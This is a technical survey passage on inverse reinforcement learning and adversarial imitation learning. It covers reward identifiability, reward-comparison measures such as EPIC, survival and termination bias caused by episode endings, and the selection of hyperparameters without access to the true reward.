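An expert that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Suppose the expert picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking the action and then continuing as well as possible. In cell 3, going left returns 2 less than going right, so this expert goes right about 88% of the time. It would go right 50% of the time under the zero reward and 98% under the doubled reward, so a researcher who knows how noisy the expert is can rule out both rewards. The noise level matters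 because an expert with half the noise would also go right 98% of the time under the true reward. The shaped reward and the reward without the bonus give exactly the same probability as the true reward, so the expert's choices in cell 3 can't rule them out.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how much ambiguity remains. They study an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, with a weight $\lambda$ on the bonus. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

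$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces precisely the observed policy $\pi$. The observer can choose $v$ freely, and it becomes the expected return from each state. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor has four cells in which the agent acts and two actions in each, so there are eight rewards to find. The policy supplies one independent probability per cell, which is four numbers. Four remain free, one for each cell. An action may look attractive because it pays now or because of where it leads, and the policy shows only the sum of the two.

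A deadline can separate them. On the last step before a deadline, only the immediate reward matters, along with any extra reward given at the end, which the observer must know. One step earlier, the next reward matters too. If the reward does not change over time, comparing an expert's choices at different times can therefore identify it up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues give conditions for this. In a deterministic task, it is enough that the agent can stay put at the start, as it can by pushing against the wall in cell 1, and that the deadline is at least one step longer than the trip to the farthest state. If the agent could stay in cell 5, a deadline of five steps would be enough. However, the expert has to plan for the deadline, and the observer needs many episodes.

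Skalse and colleagues find another ambiguity when the reward may depend on the next state. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right from cell 2 might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise stay where it is. A reward of −1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of −2 for moving and 8 for slipping, so an expert on that floor would behave the same under both. If the floor gets worse and the agent slips half the time, the second function gives an average reward of 3 per attempt, and an agent has good reason to keep coming back to cell 2. Wherever the dynamics change, the demonstrations put no limit on the average value of a learned reward that depends on the next state.

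They still conclude that the ambiguity left by demonstrations is harmless if the goal is a policy for the environment where the expert acted, because every remaining reward leads to suitable behaviour. Comparisons can, in principle, reveal more about the reward. If a judge compares all possible pieces of behaviour, and makes errors with the probabilities given by the formula for comparing two walks, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition. Both results assume unlimited data and a correct model of the expert or judge, but people seldom fit such a model exactly.

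### States the expert never enters

A good expert avoids most of the bad states in a task, so its demonstrations provide little information about them. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in states an optimal expert never visits is almost unrestricted. It only has to be low enough that the expert would not gain by going there, after accounting for any reward lost on the way.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests this with a small task called InitShift. The agent chooses left or right twice and ends at one of four leaves.

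| First choice | Second choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 |
| Left | Right | −1 |
| Right | Left | −1 |
| Right | Right | 2 |

The expert starts at the top and always goes right twice. The learner starts after a first choice of left, so it can reach only the leaves worth 1 and −1. The recordings show that neither leaf is worth more than 2, but not which is better.

Every method that relied on demonstrations failed. Those that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random choice. The expert had always gone right, so these methods tended to reward going right, which leads to −1 from the learner's starting point. Methods that learned a reward for states alone did about as well as random choice. A method that learned from comparisons succeeded because it could compare the two leaves directly, with a program answering the comparisons using the true reward. More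 recordings of the same expert would not have helped the methods that relied on demonstrations.

An algorithm may also fill such gaps in the demonstrations with guesses that look like findings. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of walkers on a grid, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks, with ten trajectories from each. Their method for finding off-limits cells correctly marked the water, which neither kind could enter, but it also marked several ordinary cells that no walker had happened to cross.

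### Watching the expert under different dynamics

A researcher can learn more about the reward by watching the expert in the corridor with the door. If the expert walks past the door, arriving in cell 5 must be worth at least 3 more than leaving, enough to offset the three extra steps. This rules out the reward without the bonus, but it does not show that the bonus is 10.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two noisy experts who pursue the same reward in environments with different dynamics or discount factors. If the environments differ enough, the two policies together identify the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "enough" in terms of shaping. In each environment, a set of shaped rewards fits the expert. The reward is identifiable if no shaping other than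 a trivial one fits both experts.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separately considers experts who differ only in their discount factor. The corridor shows why comparing such experts can help. Without discounting, the noisy expert in cell 3 goes right 88% of the time whether or not there is an arrival bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, it goes right 96% of the time with the bonus and 82% without it, because discounting shrinks both delayed bonuses and delayed penalties. Researchers can set the discount factor when they train an expert, but they can't set it for a human expert such as a taxi driver.

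The theorem assumes a task that never ends, where the leftover constant is harmless because it raises every policy's return equally. In the corridor, which ends on arrival, adding 2 to the reward for each step would make ordinary steps worth 1, and the best policy would be never to arrive.

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so the choice of environment matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method with two phases. The learner first watches the expert in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide which environment to use next. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The guaranteed error bound is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and, after the first phase, does not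 grow with the number of environments.

One test used 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. A version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The full method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with that version, so the cautious first phase that the proof requires slowed learning in practice. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the noisy expert wanders evenly, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. Demonstrations in which the expert fails to reach a goal can therefore be informative, though few people would think to collect them.

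The researchers also trained each method on sets of ten small random environments and tested it in 1,000 new ones. In the "even" sets, all ten environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the "uneven" sets some were very similar and others were outliers. The table gives the worst shortfall in return under the true reward (including the bonus for varied behaviour), multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations.

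| Method | Environments watched | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | chosen by the method | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Rotation | all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL | one | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Watching the expert in several environments made the largest difference in the even sets, where choosing those environments carefully added little. The choice mattered much more in the uneven sets. Contrary to the usual case for learned rewards, inverse reinforcement learning did worse than cloning when there was only one environment to learn from, even though a new agent could optimise the learned reward afresh in each test. The tasks had only 20 states, and the method was given the expert's exact noise level, so the numbers may not carry over to robots.

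### Grading a learned reward by training on it

Because the researchers know the true reward, they can compare a learned reward with it. The most common check is to train an agent on the learned reward and see how it behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a correct reward looks bad under this check if the training algorithm fails, and that a wrong reward can look good. For example, a user might prefer outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly chooses A, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the user's least preferred outcome.

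Many researchers also test only the agent that trained alongside the reward. A stricter test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and score that agent on the true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using rewards learned from comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse.

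Their likely explanation is that a skilled agent supplies mostly examples of good behaviour, so the reward learned from them gives little guidance to a beginner, which behaves badly for much of its early training. If this is right, learning from expert demonstrations should make the problem worse. The study did not test that. However, it cites one method that learns rewards from demonstrations and produced newly trained agents that matched the expert.

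A second test used two rooms joined by a doorway, with reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents stayed there, so the learned reward was trained on few examples from the outer room and sometimes assigned large rewards to places in it. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but nearly as many got almost no reward. Averaging five reward networks fixed this, because their errors in the outer room partly cancelled. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so testing only those would have missed both the problem and the benefit of averaging.

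### Transfer to a changed body or maze

A harder test changes the world before the new agent trains. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for it, known as AIRL. It resembles GAIL, but gives the discriminator a fixed form so that researchers can extract a reusable reward from it:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

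The term $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which the program can look up, so training adjusts only $g$ and $h$. Like GAIL's discriminator, this one outputs 0.5 once the learner matches the expert, but $f$ still varies because it equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability.

On its own, $f$ would still be a poor reward to use in other environments. Leaving aside the expert's noise, it measures how much return each action loses compared with the best one. In the corridor, that is 0 for going right, −2 for a step left and −1 for bumping into the wall. This is the true reward after shaping, with each cell's best return as the potential, and it works well there. But if the wiring is changed so that the "right" command moves the agent left, and the learned reward is a table indexed by cell and command, an agent can give the "right" command forever,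 pushing against the wall in cell 1, and receive a reward of 0 at every step.

AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two functions, $g$ and $h$. The function $g$ depends only on the state, so it cannot reward a command itself, and $h$ absorbs the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and meets a condition on how its states connect. Under the same conditions, $h$ equals the best return from each state plus a constant.

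*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) uses experts trained on a reward hidden from the learner, and reuses two transfer tasks from earlier work. In the first, the learner infers a reward from demonstrations by a four-legged simulated ant, and the researchers use that reward to train a crippled ant. In the second, the learner infers a reward from demonstrations in a maze with a passage on the left, and the researchers use it to train a new agent after moving the passage to the right. The new agents get no new demonstrations in either task.

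With the state-only reward, Fu and colleagues' new agents behaved optimally or nearly so. Methods that ignored shaping, including GAIL, failed. AIRL and GAIL scored about the same on ordinary imitation tasks, so a benchmark that reports only the learner's return in the original environment would not have shown the difference between them.

Qureshi and colleagues object to restricting the reward to states, because rewards for walking and running usually include a penalty for large movements, as HalfCheetah's does, and a function of the state alone cannot express it. They found that learners trained with AIRL's state-only reward imitated much worse than those trained with its state-action version. Their method learns a state-action reward and adds a term that encourages the agent to seek states from which it can reach many others. They report better transfer than AIRL. No theorem guarantees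 this improvement, but AIRL's guarantee covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, which few movement tasks have.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the functions directly, without training anything. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping. It replaces each reward function with a standard version:

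$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a randomly drawn state, action and next state. Shaping raises $R(s,a,s')$ by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, but it also lowers the average reward for moves that start in $s'$ or in $s$, and the first two terms in the brackets use those averages to cancel the change. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen spread of transitions:

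$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho\big(C(R_A),\, C(R_B)\big)}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for functions that differ only in shaping and positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites. In the corridor, the doubled and shaped rewards are both at distance 0 from the true reward. The reward without the arrival bonus is at about 0.26, if all 25 pairs of cells count equally and moves out of cell 5 pay nothing. EPIC therefore detects the fault before anyone builds a door. (The zero reward has no distance, since a constant has no correlation with anything.)

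A small distance also limits the damage. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

where $G_A$ is the return under $R_A$, and $K$ is large if the chosen spread of transitions gives little weight to those the two policies make. This holds even in environments that nobody has tried. As a number it is very loose. With five states, two actions, equal weights and a discount factor of 0.9, $K$ can be as high as 50, and the factor in front of $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ and the distance is then 8,000. In experiments, the distance predicted how well agents trained on a learned reward would do, and it changed little when the researchers chose a different spread of transitions.

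*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the standard version of EPIC requires rewards for transitions unlike any in the training data, where a learned function may be very inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound", meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. For example, suppose two functions both attach an enormous reward to jumping from cell 1 to cell 4, which no agent can do. Their correlation is close to 1 even if they disagree about every move an agent can make. The earlier bound still holds because the enormous reward also inflates $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$, but this makes the bound very loose.

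Outside a benchmark there is usually no true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data, on the grounds that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods all learned from the same recordings. They could all infer "−1 per step" from recordings of the old corridor, and the next agent trained on that reward would leave through the door.

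## How the hidden reward leaks back in

The recordings from the old corridor contain too little information about the reward for an agent to handle a new door. A benchmark can have the opposite problem and give the learner information about the reward that the demonstrations lack. Such a reward leak raises scores without making the method more useful to someone who has only demonstrations. Two common leaks come from the rule that ends an episode and the way researchers tune the learner.

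### What an ending gives away

An episode in the corridor ends only when the agent reaches cell 5. Suppose a learner has no demonstrations and receives −1 for every step. It will learn to walk straight to cell 5, because arriving is the only way to stop losing points. It then scores the full 6 under the true reward, although its only training signal was a constant penalty. If it received +1 for every step instead, it would learn never to arrive.

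Some standard tasks work in the same way. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. The documentation for imitation, a software library of imitation algorithms, warns that a learner can solve either task by getting only the sign of the reward right. Ending the episode when the pole falls saves training time, because nothing the agent does afterward matters. But whoever writes such an ending has to know what success or failure looks like, and that is much of what the reward expresses.

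Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) met the same problem in Atari games in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They rewarded their agents for reaching situations the agents could not predict, and never for the game score. They point out that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in *Breakout*, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks. They therefore hid the end-of-episode signal from the agents.

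Even so, with one way of encoding the screen, the curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, running out of lives brings back the opening screen, which a curious agent can already predict, so it has a reason to stay alive. The researchers suggest that game designers are good at making exploration lead to points. This link between exploration and points remains even when the ending is hidden from the agent.

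The end of an episode can also reveal much more than the reward's sign. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies tasks in which hidden costs accumulate and the total affects how likely the episode is to stop. It shows that an agent can learn the cost of each state and action only from whether the episode stops or continues at each step.

Using such a signal is legitimate if it would be available in a real application, and a robot can often detect that it has fallen over. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) explicitly treats termination as a one-bit failure signal, and its method improves both survival and goal-reaching in simulated navigation and locomotion. But imitation researchers may mistakenly credit the demonstrations with something the learner got from the termination signal.

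### Rewards with a fixed sign

GAIL's learner receives the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. Some versions use $\log D$ instead, which is never positive. In both cases the reward stops when the episode ends, which in effect assigns 0 to all the time afterwards. With the first formula, the learner tends to prolong its episodes to collect more reward, which is called survival bias. With the second, it tends to end its episodes early to avoid more negative reward, which is called termination bias.

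Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has three states, called 1, 2 and the goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator between the two compares an action's share of the expert's steps with its share of the learner's steps.

| Action | Expert's share | Looping learner's share | $D$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ |
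|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes return

$$\text{expert's route: } 0.693 + 0.99 \times 1.099 \approx 1.78$$

$$\text{looping once: } 0.693 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.693 + 0.99^3 \times 1.099 \approx 2.44$$

The discriminator correctly gives the backward step no reward, but looping has the higher return because it lets the learner collect the reward for the first step twice. (The paper prints the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base rescales every reward equally.) The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the final step were about 50 times the reward for the first, and here it is 1.6 times. Under these fixed rewards, looping forever would give an even higher return, about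 35.

The problem can persist even when the discriminator keeps changing, as it does in practice. Suppose the learner copies the expert exactly, so that $D$ is 0.5 for both of the expert's actions, and the backward step still earns 0. The expert's route then returns 1.38 and looping once returns 2.05, so further training would push the learner away from a perfect copy.

The theory of matching visits doesn't rule this out, because it treats tasks as endless. In an endless task, a constant reward favours no policy, but when episodes can end, a constant positive reward favours policies that make them last longer.

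Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) show in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that a perfect discriminator would not remove the bias either. They suppose that every expert action earns the same positive reward and every other action earns nothing. Just before the goal, a learner can alternate indefinitely between a wrong action and a right one. This earns a higher return than finishing whenever $\gamma > 1 - \gamma^2$, which holds for any discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.62, including nearly all those in common use.

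### What a learner achieves without demonstrations

On some tasks the bias helps, and it can then be mistaken for successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues rewarded a learner on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every state-action pair. The learner therefore received the same positive reward for every step until it fell. Without seeing any demonstrations, it reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

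Jena and colleagues ran the corresponding test with negative rewards on five small grid tasks. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal square. In DoorKey, it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. In the other three, an episode can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors requires the agent to open the red door before the blue one, and the episode ends when the blue one opens. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes from three training runs.

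| Reward for the learner | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, trained on 1,000 recordings | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\log D$, trained on 1,000 recordings | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| $\log 0.5$ at every step, no recordings | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |

In Empty, the recordings add nothing to what a constant negative reward achieves, so a result from Empty alone would be almost worthless as evidence of imitation. In GoToDoor, the learner without recordings heads for the nearest door, which would be the red one a quarter of the time by chance, and recordings make a large difference. RedBlueDoors provides good evidence of imitation because the learner never succeeds there without recordings. The usual GAIL reward (first row) is badly suited to tasks that the agent should finish, and it fails almost completely even with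 1,000 recordings.

Freire and colleagues built two even simpler tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, to isolate the bias. Both have three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two for up to ten steps, or enter the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every state has a reward of +1, so the agent should stay out of the third state. In EarlyTerm−, every state has a reward of −1, so the agent should enter it immediately.

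Two of three published implementations of GAIL, trained with as many steps of expert data as steps of practice, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three are presented as the same algorithm, so a researcher who tried only one of the tasks could conclude that GAIL works perfectly or fails completely, depending on the implementation.

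A method that learned from comparisons also had trouble with these tasks. It compared stretches of behaviour of equal length, and every step earns the same true reward, so every comparison was a tie. The learned reward therefore kept its random initial values, and some runs matched the expert while others did no better than random.

### A learned reward for the time after the end

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the algorithm that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed, no longer assumes that the time after an episode is worth 0. When an episode ends, the program moves the agent into an extra "absorbing" state, which it can never leave. A flag in the state description marks it, and all the other numbers are zero. The program adds this state to the expert's recordings as well as the learner's. The discriminator then judges it like any other state, and the last step of an episode earns

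$$r(s_T, a_T) + \gamma\, r_{\text{end}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{end}} + \dots = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the learned reward for being in the absorbing state. (Computing the total directly from the right-hand side made training less stable, so the algorithm builds up the value step by step.)

This changes the outcome of the three-state example even if the reward formula stays the same. Suppose the discriminator now compares discounted visits, including those to the absorbing state. Against a learner that loops once, the first step earns a reward of about 0.41, while the step to the goal and every step after the end each earn about 0.70. The expert's route has a return of about 70.0, and looping once has a return of about 69.0. Looping no longer gives the learner extra rewarded steps, because rewards continue after the goal. It only replaces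 some high-reward steps with one low-reward step and one that earns nothing.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual reality headsets supplied the demonstrations. With 600 demonstrations, a learner using the ordinary GAIL reward failed completely, while the new algorithm soon learned to imitate. Survival bias does the most harm in tasks like these, because the agent should finish quickly.

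The same fix helped AIRL, whose reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. This reward can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy behaviour. If $D$ is 0.1, for example, the reward is −2.2, and a learner that gets a run of such rewards may learn to stop them by falling over.

Jena and colleagues nevertheless recommend using this formula without absorbing states. It succeeded at least 91% of the time on their five grid tasks. They also prove that, under this formula, neither looping nor quitting early earns more reward than the expert's route. The proof assumes that the discriminator already recognises the expert's actions, which it cannot do reliably at the start of training. They also tested only tasks that the agent should finish, where an early push towards ending episodes does less harm than it would on Hopper.

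Their criticism of absorbing states is more convincing. Every episode ends in the same absorbing state, whether the agent succeeds or fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, the absorbing state counts for as much as 99 ordinary steps, so it can outweigh the few steps that distinguish the right door from the wrong one. In GoToDoor, their version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic opened the red door only 26% of the time. They rewrote the algorithm to learn only from fresh experience, so the original might do better.

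Even where absorbing states work, they don't close the leak. A CartPole expert that keeps the pole up hardly ever enters the absorbing state, so the discriminator soon learns that this state is typical of the learner and gives it a low reward. The learner then avoids dropping the pole. It now gets the sign of the reward from the demonstrations, which is better than getting it by luck from a formula. But it still needs only the sign, because the programmer's rule for ending the episode supplies the rest. According to the documentation for the imitation library, the correction only lets different algorithms exploit the leak equally. This makes comparisons between them fairer without making the task any harder.

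### Fixed-length episodes

Making every episode the same length removes this leak. In the corridor, every episode could run for 20 steps, with the agent free to wait in cell 5 once it arrived. A constant reward would then give every policy the same total, so a learner could only learn to go to cell 5 from the expert's demonstrations.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents on comparisons, removed or hid the ends of episodes because they carried information about the task even when the agent could not observe the reward. In some simulated tasks, it replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from feedback. In Atari games, it hid both lost lives and the ends of episodes, so the agent experienced one continuous game.

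*seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of tasks that includes "renovated" versions of common benchmarks. These versions remove episode boundaries and other side channels, such as a game score that appears in the image the agent sees. Their observations also contain everything the reward depends on, since otherwise no learner could infer the reward. The imitation library stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length, unless they explicitly switch the check off. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning or DAgger, which learn from individual steps and don't use episode length.

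*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps for simulated running tasks but let episodes end early in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because fixed lengths made performance there significantly worse. The drop could mean that the learners had depended on the information in the endings, or that fixed lengths made them waste much of their practice on games they had already lost.

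A fixed episode length does not guarantee sensible behaviour at the goal either. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports a test with early endings switched off on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently. GAIL's learner landed from some starting positions but hovered over the landing site from others. The paper calls this survival bias, though hovering cannot lengthen an episode that always runs to the time limit. A likelier cause is that the learned reward for sitting still on the ground was too low. The paper's own method gave that action a much higher reward, which made landing easier to learn, but learners trained with all the adversarial methods it tested still switched between hovering and landing during training.

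A third option is to let the learner decide when it has finished. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) adds a "Done" action to the end of every demonstration and ends the episode when the learner chooses that action. The learner then learns when the task is complete from the expert's demonstrations instead of from a hidden test in the environment. Training also became significantly faster because the learner could fit more episodes into the same number of steps.

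In some tasks, it matters little that the end of an episode reveals something about the reward. The imitation documentation gives the example of a robot solving a Rubik's cube in an environment that stops when the robot falls over. The robot can learn from this that it should stay upright, but almost nothing about how to solve the cube. According to the documentation, such experiments are acceptable as long as the researchers prominently disclose the leak.

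A control experiment can measure how much the environment reveals about the hidden reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that agents trained on fixed recordings that include rewards can do well even when those rewards are wrong. It therefore proposes training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the right ones, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. The untrained discriminator on Hopper is the same kind of control for imitation, and it takes little enough compute to run on every task in a benchmark.

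### Tuning with the hidden reward

The true reward can also influence the learner through researchers' choice of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of the learner's networks and how fast they change. Researchers usually train many versions with different settings and keep the one that performs best. In imitation research, they have often measured performance by the return under the true reward, so they have used that reward to choose the learner even though the learner never receives it during training.

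Choosing settings by the true reward can undo the precautions against the first leak, because the formula for the imitation reward is itself a setting. Anyone who tries both $-\log(1-D)$ and $\log D$ and keeps whichever earns more true reward has used that reward to find out whether long episodes are good. Choosing among 25 versions can in principle convey up to 4.6 bits about the reward ($\log_2 25$), compared with one bit for the sign.

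Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, measured how much this matters on nine simulated tasks. Five were standard movement tasks, including HalfCheetah and Humanoid, and four were Adroit tasks, in which a robotic hand turns a pen, moves an object, opens a door or hammers a nail. The researchers gave the learners 11 demonstrations of each movement task and 20 of each hand task, and set aside five more per task for validation. They didn't thin the recordings, because they saw little practical justification for it.

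They tested behavioural cloning, an adversarial method close to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL). PWIL trains its learner to reduce an estimate of the distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, without using a discriminator. For each algorithm and task, they trained five agents with each of 100 randomly drawn combinations of settings, for a total of 13,500 agents.

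They then simulated practitioners tuning an algorithm. Each practitioner received 25 of the 100 combinations and picked one trained agent by some criterion, and the researchers looked up that agent's true return. They repeated this 100 times for every criterion. One criterion was the true return, and the others used only information a practitioner would have without a reward.

- *Action error* is the average squared difference between the learner's actions and the expert's, in the states the expert recorded.
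- *State divergence* is the Wasserstein distance between the states the learner visits and those the expert visited. Roughly, it is how far one would have to move the learner's states, on average, to turn them into the expert's.
- *Support estimation* uses a network trained to predict the outputs of a second, random network on the expert's data. Its predictions are poor in states unlike the expert's, so a large error is a warning.
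- *Imitation return* is the total of the learner's own imitation reward.

The first two can disagree about the corridor learner that goes left in cell 1 and right everywhere else. Its action error looks moderate, but it never leaves cell 1, while the expert's steps start in cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its states are therefore 0, 1, 2 and 3 cells away from the expert's, an average of 1.5.

### What the simulated practitioners found

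State divergence was the best substitute for the true return for all three algorithms. When practitioners used it to choose the algorithm as well as the settings, their agents earned about as much as the expert on both groups of tasks. Action error did worse, though it still led to at least 75% of the expert's return for some combinations of algorithm and task. It was also a poor way to choose between algorithms, because it tended to favour cloning even where another method was better, probably because cloning minimises action error.

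Support estimation worked well on the movement tasks but less well on the hand tasks. Imitation return was usually worse than action error. The discriminator differs between training runs, so if imitation return is 500 in one run and 600 in another, the gap may reflect the discriminators more than the learners. Comparing the agents with held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference, which suggests that practitioners with few demonstrations lose little by training on all of them.

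When tuned on the true return, every algorithm matched or beat the expert on almost every task. On the hand tasks, each of the three did much worse when tuned without the reward. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that the usual research practice can significantly overestimate how well an algorithm would work where no reward exists. This overestimate applies to the algorithms individually, since a practitioner who tried all three and used state divergence to choose among them lost much less performance.

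The study also helps explain normalised scores above 1. On the pen task, cloning selected by true return did significantly better than the expert, which the researchers consider an artefact of the selection. If 25 trained learners have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of them will typically score about 1.2, so a method can appear to outperform the expert if a paper reports only its best learner.

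Choosing when to stop training raises the same problem, since a researcher can save a learner at 20 points during training and report the one with the highest true reward. Using state divergence to decide when to stop nearly always helped if the learner hadn't already mastered the task, especially for PWIL on the hand tasks. Researchers can therefore get most of this benefit without using the true reward.

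Another option that avoids using the hidden reward is to tune on a task with a known reward and reuse the settings on the task of interest. This worked better the more tasks the practitioners tuned on, but on average it never worked as well as choosing settings by state divergence on the task of interest. The adversarial method was especially sensitive to the choice of tuning task. On Humanoid, it scored 1.10 with settings chosen on Humanoid and 0.06 with settings chosen on Hopper, while cloning scored 0.65 and 0.45. An algorithm that performs better when tuned by true return can therefore be the worse choice when the true return is unavailable.

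State divergence has limits too. It needs a meaningful distance between states, which is easy to define for joint angles but not for camera images. The agents also have to act in the environment before anyone can measure the divergence. The demonstrators in this study were good at their tasks, but if a demonstrator is poor, the criterion will favour learners that are poor in the same way.

### Selecting policies without a reward since 2021

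Imitation return failed because the discriminator behind it keeps changing. Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, correct for this by scoring the expert with the same network. Their learner gets one demonstration and earns a reward for moving close to the expert's states, where "close" means that a trained network judges the expert's state to be reachable in one step. To compare versions of the learner, they use

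$$\text{relative return} = \frac{\text{learner's total under the current network}}{\text{expert's total under the current network}}$$

On three of the paper's five movement tasks, the learner's raw total rose and then fell during training, while its true return followed a different course. This was probably because the network's scoring became stricter as the network improved. Stricter scoring also lowers the expert's total, and the relative return tracked the true return on all five tasks. The paper criticises earlier work for using the environment's reward to decide when to stop training and which model to use. But its own main comparison with other methods selects every model by true return, so the hidden reward still leaks into those scores.

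Chirra and colleagues did not use the true return even for a more ambitious kind of tuning, the design of the algorithm itself. A language model wrote formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward, starting from four human-designed ones. The researchers trained a learner with each formula and kept the formulas whose learners were closest to the expert by Wasserstein distance. The language model then combined those formulas into new candidates. The final formula did better than the human-designed ones on tasks not used in the search.

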